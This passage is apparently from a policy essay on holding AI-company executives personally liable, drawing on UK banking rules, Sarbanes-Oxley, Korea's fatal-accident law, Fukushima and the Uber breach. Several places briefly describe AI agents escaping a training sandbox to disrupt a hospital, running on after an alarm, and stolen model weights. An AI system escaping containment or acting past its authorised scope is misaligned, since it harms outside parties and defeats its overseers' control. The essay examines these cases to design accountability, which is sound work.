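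Abarca's case is the closest parallel in banking to the failures at AI companies in 2026. It involved a technical system and a supplier that nobody had checked well enough, and nobody was accused of dishonesty. If an executive at Anthropic had assured the board, without checking, that its contractor's test environments were sealed off from the internet, that executive would have been in much the same position as Abarca.

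The penalty would not frighten many AI executives, though. TSB's fine was about 600 times as large. The hypothetical chief executive who stood to gain $20 million by skipping a safeguard would skip it even if he were certain to be fined as much as Abarca. A ban from the industry would worry him more, but the PRA did not ban Abarca.

### Who gets punished

The best-known senior manager penalised under the regime is Jes Staley. In 2016, as chief executive of Barclays, he tried to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a banker he had helped to hire. The regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018, and he kept his job. The FCA later banned him from senior posts in finance and fined him £1.8 million, concluding that he had recklessly let Barclays mislead it about his friendship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban but reduced the fine to £1.1 million.

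In September 2026 the FCA fined the hedge fund founder Crispin Odey £1,529,374 and banned him for lack of integrity, according to the FCA's *2026 fines* (2026). In April it decided to fine Carlos Fuenmayor, the chief executive of BancTrust Investment Bank, £99,600 for failing to disclose information. Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* reports that he has taken the case to the tribunal. The FCA pursued all three men over their own conduct, not over how well they supervised a business. Supervision cases like Abarca's are rarer, and an AI law would need cases of that kind.

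Most investigations end without any penalty. The figures below come from FCA replies to freedom of information requests. One reply, FOI9138, covers the early years, and a later one covers 2022 to 2024. The figures exclude cases brought by the PRA alone, such as Abarca's.

| FCA investigations of senior managers | 2016 to 2020 | From January 2022 to some point in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine or public censure | 1 | 2 |
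| Ban | 1 | 0 |
| Formal promise to do or stop doing something | 1 | 0 |
| No formal action | 15 | 28 |
| Total closed | 18 | 30 |

Only five of these 48 investigations led to a formal outcome. Some of the others ended because the evidence was too weak, and in others the FCA dealt with the problem less formally. The FCA opened 11 investigations of senior managers in 2023 but only one in the part of 2024 its reply covers. The law firm Ashurst reports a marked increase since then.

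### Whether bankers behave better

A regime that brings few cases could still work well if it makes managers more careful. When the PRA evaluated the banking regime in 2020, nearly all the firms it surveyed said behaviour had improved. But the firms were answering a regulator that can fine them, and banks were also adjusting to stricter rules on capital and bonuses, which may have changed behaviour too. Nobody has found a good comparison group of banks without named managers.

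Better evidence comes from the 58 responses the government received after asking in 2025 how to cut the cost of the regime. According to its reply, *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), a large majority wanted to take annual certification out of the statute, and several said that the certificate had become a formality. Most also wanted fewer senior manager roles, but only if individual accountability survived. Some firms may have added that condition out of politeness, but since they had been asked what to cut, it suggests that the industry sees some value in naming managers.

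In October 2026 the regulators proposed to abolish certification, which covers about 139,000 people, and to let firms simply notify them of some senior appointments, such as the head of internal audit. Managers would remain answerable for their areas, and firms would still have to keep their statements and maps up to date. The FCA estimates that the regime costs firms £434.5 million a year and that this would fall by about 53 per cent, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). National Law Review's *UK FCA and PRA Consult on Further Reforms to Senior Managers* (2026) reports that the regulators accept that lighter rules may bring somewhat more risk. Many of the changes depend on a bill that was in committee in the House of Commons in late November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

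An AI law could therefore leave out the most expensive layer, which would mean checking thousands of engineers every year. Naming a few dozen people at each large developer would cost very little by comparison.

### The crime of wrecking a bank

Separately, section 36 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013* makes it a crime for a senior manager to take or agree to a decision that causes his bank to fail, or not to do what he could to stop that decision. The prosecutor must prove that the manager was aware of a risk of failure, that his conduct fell "far below what could reasonably be expected" of someone in his position, and that the decision caused the failure. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison.

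Nobody appears to have been charged in the ten years since the offence took effect. City A.M.'s *Jail bankers for failure?* (2016) called it an "unworkable paper tiger" on the day it came into force. A lawyer quoted in Financial Reporter's *'Reckless' senior bankers face jail under new law* thought it very unlikely that anyone would ever be convicted, because there was so much to prove. The lack of cases is weak evidence that the offence is too hard to prove, since very few British banks have failed since 2016. Silicon Valley Bank's British arm failed in 2023, but its trouble started with its parent in California.

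The parliamentary commission expected prosecutions to be difficult but hoped the offence would make managers "pause for thought". Black and Kershaw, in *Criminalising Bank managers*, shared that hope but worried about what would happen if prosecutors never brought a case, or brought one and lost. The threat of prosecution probably loses some of its force if nobody is prosecuted for a decade.

The commission's first version of the offence would have applied only if taxpayers had to pay. Financier Worldwide's *Reckless misconduct is a headline grabbing novelty* pointed out that a guilty banker could escape liability by hiding the problem and letting the bank collapse, and that an honest one would be afraid to ask for help. Parliament removed that condition. An AI offence could easily repeat the mistake, for instance by applying only when a company had to call in the intelligence services. The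 law should encourage an executive who finds spies in his network to ask for that help.

If Parliament rewrote section 36 to cover stolen weights, it would fit Case A better than it fits most bank failures. In Case A, the chief executive postpones a security upgrade and a foreign intelligence service copies the model. The case involves a single decision, and the memo proves he knew of the risk. It would still be difficult to prove that the delay caused the theft.

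### Punishing the signature

America took a different approach after Enron and WorldCom collapsed amid accounting frauds. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed company to sign a certificate with its financial reports. Anyone who signs knowing that the report does not meet the legal requirements faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million for doing so wilfully. The crime is signing the false certificate, so prosecutors do not have to prove that the executive arranged the fraud.

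To convict a chief executive of false certification under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a prosecutor must prove that he knew the report he certified was false. The first chief executive charged under the Act was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. All five people who had served as his finance chief pleaded guilty to crimes connected with the fraud. Scrushy said that they had hidden it from him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him. Four years later a civil judge, who needed less proof, found that he had known and ordered him to pay $2.9 billion. Prosecutors have rarely charged executives with false certification since, and when they do, they usually charge them with fraud as well.

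The certificates probably had more effect inside companies. Many chief executives began asking their subordinates to sign certificates for their own departments, so subordinates had to report bad news or lie in writing. The accounting researchers Cohen, Dey and Lys found that after 2002 companies manipulated their accounting estimates less, but did more to improve their profits by changing real decisions, such as cutting research spending. These shifts cannot be attributed to the certificates alone, because the Act made many other changes at the same time and executives had just watched Enron's bosses disgraced.

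A certificate for AI would have to be specific. If the chief executive in Case A had to certify each quarter that the weights were "adequately protected", he could sign and later dispute what "adequately" meant. Having to certify that no urgent security request was outstanding would force him to disclose the delay or commit a crime. Disclosure would not protect the weights, but a regulator could then order the upgrade.

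### Two British technology laws

Parliament has since extended the idea of a named manager to technology companies. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator, Ofcom, can require a platform to name a senior manager responsible for answering Ofcom's request for information. If the company refuses or lies, the named manager can go to prison for up to two years for failing to take all reasonable steps to prevent it. Managers can also be guilty of an offence if they agree to let a platform defy certain orders to protect children, or if it does so because they neglected their duties.

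Ofcom has so far fined companies. In October 2025, for example, it fined the forum 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests. No senior manager appears to have been prosecuted. A manager who lives abroad and never visits Britain has little to fear, which is also a problem for any British law aimed at AI companies in California.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company responsible for a self-driving car to nominate a person who answers for the safety information the company gives the government. If that information is false or missing, the company and individuals can be prosecuted. Individuals face up to two years in prison, or up to 14 if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The government plans to start the full system in 2027, so it is still untested.

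Both Acts make it easier to know whom to charge. But their penalties are mostly for what managers tell the regulator, and a chief executive who was honest about poor safeguards would commit no offence under these provisions.

### A map for an AI developer

An AI law based on the banking rules would start with a list of responsibilities, which might look like this.

| Responsibility | Who might hold it | Steps an inspector could check |
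|---|---|---|
| Security of the weights | Head of security | Two people approve every copy; each known weakness has a deadline |
| Containment during training and tests | Head of research | Staff test the sandbox before each run, including any part a contractor built |
| Release | Head of product | Safety tests are complete before launch, or somebody has signed a waiver |
| Shutdown | Head of operations | Someone on duty at all hours can stop any run without asking permission |
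| Budget, disputes and anything not listed | Chief executive | Every urgent request from the others gets a written answer |

The person responsible for shutdown should not report to the head of research, whose experiments he may have to interrupt.

In Case A, the regulator would first have to show that the company had broken a rule on protecting weights. It would then consider the head of security and the chief executive. The head of security would have a good defence, because he had found the weakness and asked for the upgrade in writing. The chief executive controlled the budget and refused the request, so he would need to show that postponing the upgrade was reasonable, perhaps because he had restricted access to the weights in the meantime. If he had taken no such precautions and had only protected the launch date, the regulator could fine or ban him.

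Poor protection is itself the breach, so the regulator could act before spies stole anything, provided it knew about the problem. If the law copied the banks' rule on disclosure, the head of security might have to tell the regulator that the chief executive had refused an urgent request. The regulator could then act on information that now stays in a company memo until a lawsuit.

All this depends on a regulator with the power to approve and remove AI executives, which neither America nor Britain has. The department proposed in the Sanders-Casar bill could take on that role, since it would already be granting charters.

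A map of managers' responsibilities would also have been useful at OpenAI in June 2026, when on-call staff let a run continue after an alarm. If the map had named a manager responsible for shutdown, a regulator could have asked why he had not made sure that such an alarm would reach him.

It is harder to say what he could reasonably have done about 1,200 agents. The Mills Review, a July 2026 study of AI in retail finance, considered a similar problem in banks. It found that responsibility may be clear while meaningful human control over an autonomous system is hard to demonstrate, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). Nobody can read 70,000 messages as they arrive, so the manager would have to take reasonable steps earlier, when deciding how many agents to run at once and which events should stop them automatically.

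### Scapegoats

Critics could object that naming someone in advance gives the company a scapegoat. A chief executive could appoint a head of security, give him half the money he needs, and then blame him as the named manager if the model weights are stolen. British banking offers some support for this worry. After the financial crisis, regulators punished Cummings but neither of the chief executives he had worked under. After the TSB failure, they fined Abarca but not the chief executive, who lost his job.

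Firms have also assigned responsibility freely. Abarca held his post under a category for senior managers whose jobs fit nowhere else. The regulators now think firms have used this category too often, and want to abolish it and move its responsibilities to other senior managers. That should shift some responsibilities to more senior people, although firms warned in the 2025 consultation that cutting too many roles could leave the remaining managers with too much responsibility.

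An investigation can hurt someone who did nothing wrong. The FCA took no formal action in 28 of the 30 more recent cases in the table. According to Ashurst, the investigations the FCA closed between November 2024 and July 2025 lasted 62 months on average, though many of them did not concern senior managers. Five years under suspicion is a severe penalty for a head of security who was careful, and the risk of it may lead good candidates to refuse the job.

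But companies can find scapegoats without a map, and can then choose them after the event. The map at least sets out in advance what the head of security is responsible for, and it also names the chief executive. The reasonable steps test helps a subordinate who had no budget, because it depends on what someone in his position could have done. A regulator that approves appointments can also refuse a head of security who has the title but no authority.

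A legislature could go further and provide that when a manager asks for a safeguard and his superior refuses, the superior becomes responsible for its absence. Managers would then have good reason to ask for every safeguard they could think of. A chief executive who received 50 urgent memos a month could say, with some justification, that he had not known which one mattered. To prevent that, the law could require the head of security to rank his requests and say which ones he would stop a launch for.

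## Prosecuting chief executives after deaths: mines, factories and Fukushima

Under South Korea's Serious Accidents Punishment Act, in force since January 2022, the heads of companies can go to prison if workers die, whereas a careless manager under British banking rules risks a fine or the end of his career. The Act is probably the best evidence of what would happen if a country threatened AI leaders with prison.

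### A law aimed at the top

Korean courts used to punish plant managers for fatal accidents, but not the executives who set the safety budget. Companies had so many layers of management that prosecutors found it hard to hold anyone senior responsible, according to Asia Business Daily's *The Framework of the Serious Accident Punishment Act*. In 2018 a conveyor belt at a power station killed Kim Yong-gyun, a 24-year-old who worked for a subcontractor. The courts acquitted the head of the company that ran the station because he had no specific responsibility for safety measures there.

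The *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021) requires whoever represents a business and has overall authority over it to provide the people and money for a safety system, take steps to stop accidents from happening again, carry out official orders to correct hazards, and make the arrangements needed to comply with safety law. If a worker dies because the executive neglected these duties, a judge can impose a prison sentence of at least a year, a fine of up to 1 billion won (about $750,000), or both. The one-year minimum doesn't guarantee time in prison, because the judge can impose only a fine or suspend the prison term, which leaves the executive free unless he offends again.

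Duties like these would matter a great deal in Case B, where agents leave a training run and disrupt a hospital. The chief executive had not heard of any alarm, but a prosecutor could ask whether he had set up and paid for a system that would have reported it to him. The Korean act would probably not apply because, apart from workers, it protects only people harmed by defective products, public facilities or vehicles, and it defines a product as a movable thing.

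At first the act covered only businesses with 50 or more workers. Employers asked for two more years before it applied to smaller businesses, but parliament did not agree, and since January 2024 it has covered those with five or more workers. South Korea's Supreme Court (대법원, 2026) has ruled that judges must normally count the workers at all of a company's sites together, so a large company cannot avoid the act by running many small factories.

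### Suspended sentences

The courts have convicted most defendants but jailed very few, according to figures that the court administration gave to a member of parliament (장, 2026, *중대재해로 사람 죽어도 10명 중 9명 ‘집행유예’*).

| Outcome of first trial, January 2022 to June 2026 | Defendants, including companies |
|---|---|
| Suspended prison term | 98 |
| Prison term served | 9 |
| Fine | 75 |
| Acquittal | 16 |
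| Not broken down | 30 |
| Total | 228 |

Of the 85 managers whose convictions had become final by June 2026, three went to prison. The fines on their companies averaged 98 million won, about 2 per cent of the maximum.

The cases also move slowly. In August 2025 the National Assembly Research Service, which advises parliament, found that 917 of 1,252 cases were still under investigation, according to Asia Business Daily's *Director Lee*. The acquittal rate was 10.7 per cent, more than three times the rate for criminal cases in general.

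An executive's record can affect whether he is jailed. In the first case to reach judgment, a worker fell from the fifth floor of a building site that had no safety railings, and the chief executive received a suspended sentence. In the second, a steel heat shield weighing more than a tonne fell on a subcontractor's worker, and the judge jailed the head of the steel company for a year. Asia Business Daily reported that both companies had settled with the bereaved families, but that the steel executive had been fined before.

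Chief executives do not always go to prison, even after repeated deaths. Five workers died in four accidents at a SeAH Besteel factory in about two years. In November 2026 a judge convicted the former chief executive over two of the accidents and gave him a suspended two-year prison sentence, partly because the company had settled with the families and made improvements afterwards. A trade union federation objected that the company owed compensation anyway, according to 세계일보's *노동자 5명 숨졌는데 경영책임자 집유라니…” 노동계 세아베스틸 판결 반발*. The federation has a point, because counting settlements in this way lets a rich company buy its chief executive a lighter sentence.

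The most powerful people may escape punishment. Two days after the act took effect, a quarry belonging to Sampyo Industries collapsed and killed three workers. Prosecutors charged Jeong Do-won, the chairman of the wider Sampyo group, but a judge acquitted him in February 2026. Prosecutors have appealed. Sampyo Industries had its own chief executive, safety staff and budget, and the judge found too little evidence that Jeong had ordered the dangerous digging, according to Asia Business Daily's *Serious Accidents Punishment Act Sways Amid Acquittals and Sentence Reductions*. An opinion piece, 오마이뉴스's *유족과 합의하면 모든 게 바뀐다... 제대로 책임 물으려면*, objects that the judge accepted that Jeong had decided to raise output and had told the company to quarry below the stockyard that collapsed. It argues that if the ruling stands, the head of a business group can avoid liability just by giving up his title at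 the subsidiary. An AI law that named only the chief executive would have the same weakness at a company where a founder controls the votes but someone else is chief executive.

Courts sometimes still punish lower-level managers but not the chief executive. After a tow tractor crushed a repairman at an air cargo company in Incheon, the court acquitted the chief executive and gave suspended sentences to the safety manager and a team leader, according to 서울신문's *견인차 점검하다 바퀴에 끼여 30대 사망…업체 대표 ‘중처법’ 무죄* (2026).

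### The Aricell fire

The heaviest sentence under the act followed a fire at Aricell, a lithium battery maker. On 24 June 2024, batteries exploded on the second floor of its factory in Hwaseong, south of Seoul, and 23 workers died, 17 of them Chinese. Partitions and a temporary wall stood between most of the victims and the exit. Investigators found that the company had held no fire drills, and a battery had exploded at the factory two days before the fire.

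Prosecutors charged the chief executive, Park Soon-kwan, with failing to check for hazards or prepare a manual for serious accidents. His lawyers argued that he was chief executive only in name, and that nobody could have foreseen the defects in the batteries. In September 2025 the trial court sentenced him and his son, who ran the factory's operations, to 15 years each. The Korea Herald's *Aricell CEO’s sentence cut to 4 years in deadly fire case* reports that in April 2026 an appeal court reduced Park's term to four years and his son's to seven. The Supreme Court upheld both sentences on 20 October.

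The appeal court took account of the company's settlements with the families. It also acquitted the son on charges about emergency exits. The safety rules required an exit in each building where people handled dangerous materials, and the court held that an exit on the first floor was enough, though 21 of the victims were on the second. The result is harsh for the families, but criminal courts are right not to invent duties. An AI law could fail in the same way if it required "a barrier" around each test environment, because an executive whose barrier had an obvious hole might be acquitted.

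The courts were stricter on foreseeability. The Supreme Court agreed that Aricell's rules for assessing risk had not properly allowed for the danger of lithium exploding, according to The Korea Times' *Battery CEO's 4-year sentence upheld over fire that killed 23, mostly foreigners* (2026). Park did not have to know which battery would explode. By the same reasoning, a company that trains agents to hack should plan for them hacking someone it did not choose as a target.

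### Whether fewer workers die

Compensation records, which go back to before the act, show little change, with 828 deaths from workplace accidents in 2021 and 827 in 2024. A newer official count covers deaths in which the employer may have broken safety law, but it starts in 2022, so there are no earlier figures for comparison. From January to September it recorded 510 deaths in 2022, 459 in 2023, 443 in 2024, 457 in 2025 and 366 in 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026).

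The 20 per cent fall in 2026 came more than four years after the act took effect and about a year after President Lee Jae-myung's government began what it called a war on industrial accidents. Comparing businesses of different sizes gives some idea of the cause. The figures below come from 경향신문's *‘산재와의 전쟁’ 1년 만에…상반기 산재 사망자 수 ‘역대 최저치’* (2026), some of them calculated by subtraction.

| Workers at the business | Deaths, first half of 2025 | Deaths, first half of 2026 | Change |
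|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 (exempt from the act) | 88 | 67 | −24% |
| 5 to 49 | 88 | 79 | −10% |
| 50 or more | 111 | 107 | −4% |

The businesses that improved most were those whose owners cannot be imprisoned under the act, so stricter inspections are a likelier explanation than the threat to chief executives. A slump in construction may also have helped, since the number of insured construction workers had fallen for 38 consecutive months. The labour ministry replies that the workforce shrank by only 4 to 5 per cent while the number of building sites rose, according to 세계일보's *3분기 누적 산재 사망자 처음으로 300명대…지난해 대비 20% 감소*. Construction deaths fell by more than a quarter over the first nine months, so the slump can hardly explain the whole decline.

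The act's staggered introduction allows a rough test of whether the threat of prison saved lives. From 2022 to 2024 the act applied only to businesses with 50 or more workers, so if the threat worked, deaths should have fallen there first. The National Assembly Research Service looked at the first three years and found no significant fall except at workplaces with 5 to 49 workers, most of which the act had covered for only one of those years. This is evidence against a strong effect, but it is not conclusive. Owners of small businesses may have prepared early because they knew the act would later cover them, and fatal accidents are rare enough for chance to affect the comparison.

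Other research examines whether companies changed how they work. 민주노동연구원 (2025), the research institute of a trade union federation, asked safety staff from both unions and management whether companies had built the safety systems that the act requires. These staff know their workplaces well, but their answers cannot isolate the act's effect on deaths. 이데일리's *CEO 처벌 커지자 달라진 기업…안전 예산, R&D보다 빨리 늘었다* (2026) reports that safety budgets have grown faster than research budgets, though some of that money may have gone on paperwork to protect the chief executive.

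The figures for large disasters are the most worrying for anyone who wants to copy the act for AI. In the first nine months of 2026, deaths from falls dropped from 199 to 124. Deaths from fires and explosions rose from 26 to 38, despite fewer such accidents, according to 이 (2026), in *산재 사망 역대 최저인데…화재·폭발 사망은 46% 늘었다*. One factory fire in March killed 14 people. One bad year proves little about rare events, but disasters usually need several hidden faults at once, which are harder for an inspector to see than a missing railing. A serious escape by AI agents would be more like a disaster of this kind than a fall.

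President Lee doubts the value of punishing people after the event. He wants strong penalties for companies that leave out safety measures, even if no one has been hurt, and thinks the company that profits should bear the cost. From 2027, companies where three or more workers die in a year can face a surcharge of up to 5 per cent of operating profit, according to 세계일보's *산재 사망 첫 300명대… 강력규제 통했나*. The surcharge falls on the company, as he wants, but it still depends on deaths.

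Supporters of the act could reply that South Korea has not really tried prison, since nearly everyone convicted gets a suspended sentence. The Aricell trial judges made a similar argument when they passed their 15-year sentences. A Supreme Court committee has since drafted guidelines that suggest 18 months to four years for a typical fatal case and up to 15 years for the worst (백, *중대재해로 사망시 사업주 최대 징역 15년…첫 양형기준 마련*). The guidelines would not be binding, and they treat a settlement with the family as a reason for leniency. Longer recommended terms will make little difference unless judges suspend fewer sentences.

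### Why small bosses go to prison

More than half of the Korean companies convicted in the act's first 31 months were construction firms with fewer than 50 workers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Half of the Convictions Under the Serious Accident Punishment Act*. The pattern is similar in Britain and Australia, though their laws are quite different.

In a large company, no single person may know enough to be guilty. On 6 March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water poured in and 193 people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, the officer responsible for checking them had gone to the bridge, and the captain could not see them from there. Managers ashore had dismissed captains' requests for a warning light. An official inquiry found the company "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from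 top to bottom. But the manslaughter trial of the company and several of its staff collapsed in 1990. The old "directing mind" rule still applied, and the judge found no evidence that anyone senior had recognised an obvious risk of the ship sailing with its doors open.

In March 1993 four teenagers drowned while canoeing in Lyme Bay, on the south coast of England, on a trip organised by a small activity centre. Two instructors had left the centre months before because they thought it unsafe, and had written to warn its managing director, Peter Kite. He ran the business himself and had read the letter. A jury convicted both him and his company of manslaughter. He was jailed for three years, which an appeal court cut to two.

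Parliament tried to fix the problem with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. An organisation is now guilty if a gross failure in how it managed its activities caused a death and senior management played a substantial part in that failure. Prosecutors no longer need to find one guilty director, but the offence applies only to organisations, and an individual cannot be convicted of it even as an accomplice. The punishment for the company is a fine. To imprison a director, prosecutors must still prove gross negligence manslaughter against him personally, or use a health and safety offence based on his consent, connivance or neglect, which carries a maximum of two years. Most of the companies convicted under the Act have been small or medium-sized.

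Australia has gone further on paper. Its states and territories have made industrial manslaughter a crime for which senior officers, as well as companies, can be prosecuted. The maximum prison sentence is 20 years in Queensland and 25 in Victoria and New South Wales. Under Queensland's law, a senior officer is guilty if their negligence substantially contributed to a worker's death, even if it was not the only cause.

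Queensland's first conviction for industrial manslaughter, in 2020, was of Brisbane Auto Recycling, a small company whose worker died when a forklift reversed into him. The court fined the company A$3 million. Its two directors received suspended sentences for the lesser offence of recklessly exposing the worker to danger. The first individual jailed for industrial manslaughter in the state was Jeffrey Owen, who ran a small repair business. He was driving a forklift himself when a generator fell off it and killed a man who was helping him, so there was no question about whether he knew the conditions in his yard. In 2022 a judge sentenced him to five years, to be suspended after 18 months.

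These cases suggest that the executives with the most power to do harm are the least likely to face prison. Their companies also have better lawyers, which may explain part of the difference. In 1987 an American appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees of a bank knew, so the bank could be guilty even if no single employee knew everything. This method makes it easier to convict a company, but it would be unfair to use it against the chief executive, who would be treated as knowing everything the employees knew.

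According to OpenAI, the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in were scattered among several teams in the same way. A law that punished the chief executive only for what he knew would give him a reason to leave them scattered. The Korean duty to set up a safety system and the British banking rules avoid this problem because they make him responsible for whether warnings reach him.

### One year for Don Blankenship

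Prosecutors can sometimes show that the head of a large company knew a great deal. On 5 April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Investigators concluded that a cutting machine had ignited methane and that coal dust had carried the blast through the tunnels. The company should have cleared the dust or made it harmless with crushed rock. Its chief executive was Don Blankenship.

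Blankenship was unusually easy to connect to the mine. He received daily reports of its safety violations, and production reports as often as every half hour. He recorded his own telephone calls, which prosecutors played to the jury. In one, he said of the federal mine safety agency, MSHA, "Maybe if it weren't for MSHA, we'd blow ourselves up." In the 15 months before the explosion, only two other American mines received a larger number of serious safety citations. A colleague responsible for compliance told him that more miners would mean fewer violations, but he kept pressing for more coal.

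Even so, prosecutors did not charge him with killing anybody. In December 2015 a jury found him guilty of conspiring to wilfully violate mine safety standards, a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of one year in prison. The jury acquitted him of the more serious charges, which concerned lying to investors and regulators about the company's safety record. He could have faced 30 years if convicted on every charge. In April 2016 the judge sentenced him to the maximum year and fined him $250,000. An appeal court upheld the conviction in 2017, accepting that reckless disregard of the safety rules could count as wilful.

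Prosecutors charged Blankenship with conspiring to break the rules, so they did not have to prove that his decisions had caused the explosion, but the charge led to only a short sentence. A superintendent at the mine had already received 21 months, and the former president of another Massey subsidiary 42 months, for offences that included warning miners when inspectors were coming. Congress did not raise the maximum penalty for wilful safety violations after the disaster.

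An AI prosecution built in the same way would work well in Case A, where the chief executive postpones a security upgrade despite a written warning and a foreign intelligence service copies the weights. The prosecutor could rely on the warning and leave the intelligence service out of the case. But the chief executive would have to have broken a security rule, and a legislature that wanted a prison term of more than a year would have to write it into the statute beforehand.

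### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

Executives from TEPCO, the Tokyo electricity company, were prosecuted after a rare kind of disaster for which the warning had been uncertain. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a tsunami over the company's nuclear plant at Fukushima, where most of the reactor buildings stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. The water knocked out the backup power that kept the reactors cool, and three melted down.

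In 2002 a government research body estimated that a magnitude 8 earthquake of the kind that causes large tsunamis could happen anywhere along a long stretch of the trench off Japan's east coast, including the part near Fukushima. It put the chance of one somewhere along the stretch at about 20 per cent in 30 years. In 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that such an earthquake could hit the plant with a wave of up to 15.7 metres. Sakae Muto, an executive in the nuclear division, heard the result in June. In July he decided to ask a society of civil engineers to study the method before the company built any defences. The study was unfinished when the tsunami came. TEPCO had told the nuclear regulator about the wave estimate four days earlier.

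Public prosecutors twice decided not to charge anyone. Japanese law allows a panel of citizens to override such decisions, and one forced a trial of Muto, his colleague Ichiro Takekuro and the former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata. They were charged with professional negligence causing death and injury, including the deaths of 44 patients from a hospital and a care home during or after a chaotic evacuation. Court-appointed lawyers acted as prosecutors and asked for five years in prison.

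The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in September 2019, and the High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023. Katsumata died in October 2024, which ended the case against him. In March 2025 the Supreme Court made the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro final.

The District Court reasoned that the only sure way to prevent the accident would have been to shut the plant until protective work was complete, because a sea wall or waterproof doors begun in 2008 might not have been ready by March 2011. Since a shutdown would have been a drastic step for a company that supplied electricity to millions of people, the court required firm grounds for expecting a tsunami higher than 10 metres. It decided that the 2002 assessment did not provide them. Experts disagreed about the assessment, the government had not used it in its own disaster plans, and the regulator had not ordered any plant to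 shut down. The Supreme Court likewise held that the executives could not have recognised a wave of that height as a realistic possibility.

So the executives did not have to foresee the exact earthquake, but a theoretical possibility was not enough. Few people would want to jail a manager for doubting one of the many alarming estimates that reach a large company, but this standard also lets an executive respond to a disturbing forecast by commissioning another study, which leaves the forecast uncertain until the study ends. In a shareholders' suit over the same decisions, a civil court found the assessment reliable enough to act on, although a higher court later disagreed.

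Hindsight may make the estimate look better than it was, because the wave was roughly as high as the subsidiary had calculated, but the earthquake that caused it was far larger than anyone had assumed. Still, a 20 per cent chance in 30 years is hardly remote for a plant that can make whole towns uninhabitable, even if only part of that chance concerned the stretch near Fukushima. I think the court asked a fair question about shutting the plant, but its answer was weaker for relying so heavily on whether cheaper defences would have been finished in time.

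### When an executive has predicted the disaster

Leaders of AI companies have given much stronger warnings than TEPCO ever received, and Amodei has published an estimate of the probability of a civilisational catastrophe. A prosecutor could argue that an executive can hardly dismiss his own published estimate, and so could not use TEPCO's main defence, which was that Muto doubted an estimate made by someone else.

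The prosecutor could add that courts seldom require anyone to foresee a harm in detail. Marjorie Knoller did not know which neighbour her dogs would attack, or when. If a chief executive says that AI systems may escape human control and one of his then does, the harm is of the kind he described, even if nobody predicted the flaw that let it escape. Altman's statement to the UN Security Council that training requires an extremely strong case for control would be even more awkward for his defence. If his company had no such case for a particular training run, a jury might think his conduct was wrong by his own standard.

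His lawyer could reasonably reply that knowing about a general danger is different from knowing about a specific fault. Amodei's figure covers everything that might go wrong with AI, over an unstated number of years, including things done by other companies and by governments. It is not an estimate of the risk that a particular sandbox would fail on a particular night. The Fukushima courts had a forecast for a particular coast and a calculation for a particular plant, and still found them too uncertain. Altman's standard may also be stricter than the law's, and a person who argues for a stricter rule is not reckless just because he follows the existing one.

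Some warnings may not reflect what the speaker believes. Critics have long suspected that AI executives talk about catastrophe partly to make their products sound powerful. An executive on trial might truthfully tell the jury that he had been exaggerating, though this would be an odd defence.

I think the defence is right that a general warning does not prove that an executive knew of the specific risk. By itself, it should not prove recklessness about a specific system either. The warning is much more relevant to how careful he should have been. Someone who thinks his product might end civilisation has more reason than most people to ask who monitors its alarms at night, and under a gross negligence standard, a jury could fairly expect him to have asked. The same standard would apply to a rival who had always mocked such fears.

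Near misses are better evidence than speeches that a danger was foreseeable. After the break-ins of 2026, the chief executive in Case B therefore has a weaker defence than Muto, who had no earlier flood of that size at the plant to learn from. The chief executive also only had to pause one test for a few days while somebody checked its sandbox, and on the Tokyo court's reasoning a smaller sacrifice should require less certainty about the danger. If the only sure precaution had been to stop training advanced models altogether, he would be in much the same position as TEPCO's executives, and a court might well acquit him.

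In Case A, the company's own head of security warns specifically about its weights. Commissioning a second opinion, as Muto did, would help the chief executive only if he restricted access to the weights while waiting for it.

The strongest reason against using executives' public warnings as evidence against them is that, after the first conviction, lawyers would tell executives to stop giving such warnings. The public and legislators would then hear less about the dangers from the people who see the systems first, and executives who kept quiet would be safer from prosecution than those who had been frank. A statute could prevent this by barring prosecutors from using general public statements about AI to prove what an executive knew, while still letting them use internal forecasts, test results and memos. Prosecutors would lose little, because a company's own test results are usually much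 better evidence about a particular system than its chief executive's speeches.

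## Security breaches: punished for the loss or for hiding it

An executive who fears prosecution may also keep quiet about an incident that has already happened. That does more harm than keeping quiet about a prediction, because other companies could have used the details to protect themselves. Data breaches are the closest precedent for the theft of a model. After breaches, American authorities have mostly pursued executives for deceiving people about security and rarely for poor security alone.

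### Paying hackers to keep quiet

In 2014 a hacker stole the details of tens of thousands of Uber drivers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, began to investigate the company's security. The next year Uber hired Joe Sullivan, a former computer crime prosecutor, as its chief security officer. In November 2016 he testified to the FTC under oath. Ten days later he learned that hackers had used the same weakness to take records on about 57 million users and drivers, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*.

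Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out". Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a program meant for researchers who report security flaws, and the hackers signed agreements in which they falsely stated that they had taken no data. Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, about the deal but kept it from the company's general counsel. He also kept approving statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the hackers had just taken unencrypted data. When a new chief executive asked in 2017 what had happened, Sullivan repeated the false claim that the hackers had taken no data. The new chief executive learned the truth, fired Sullivan and made the breach public.

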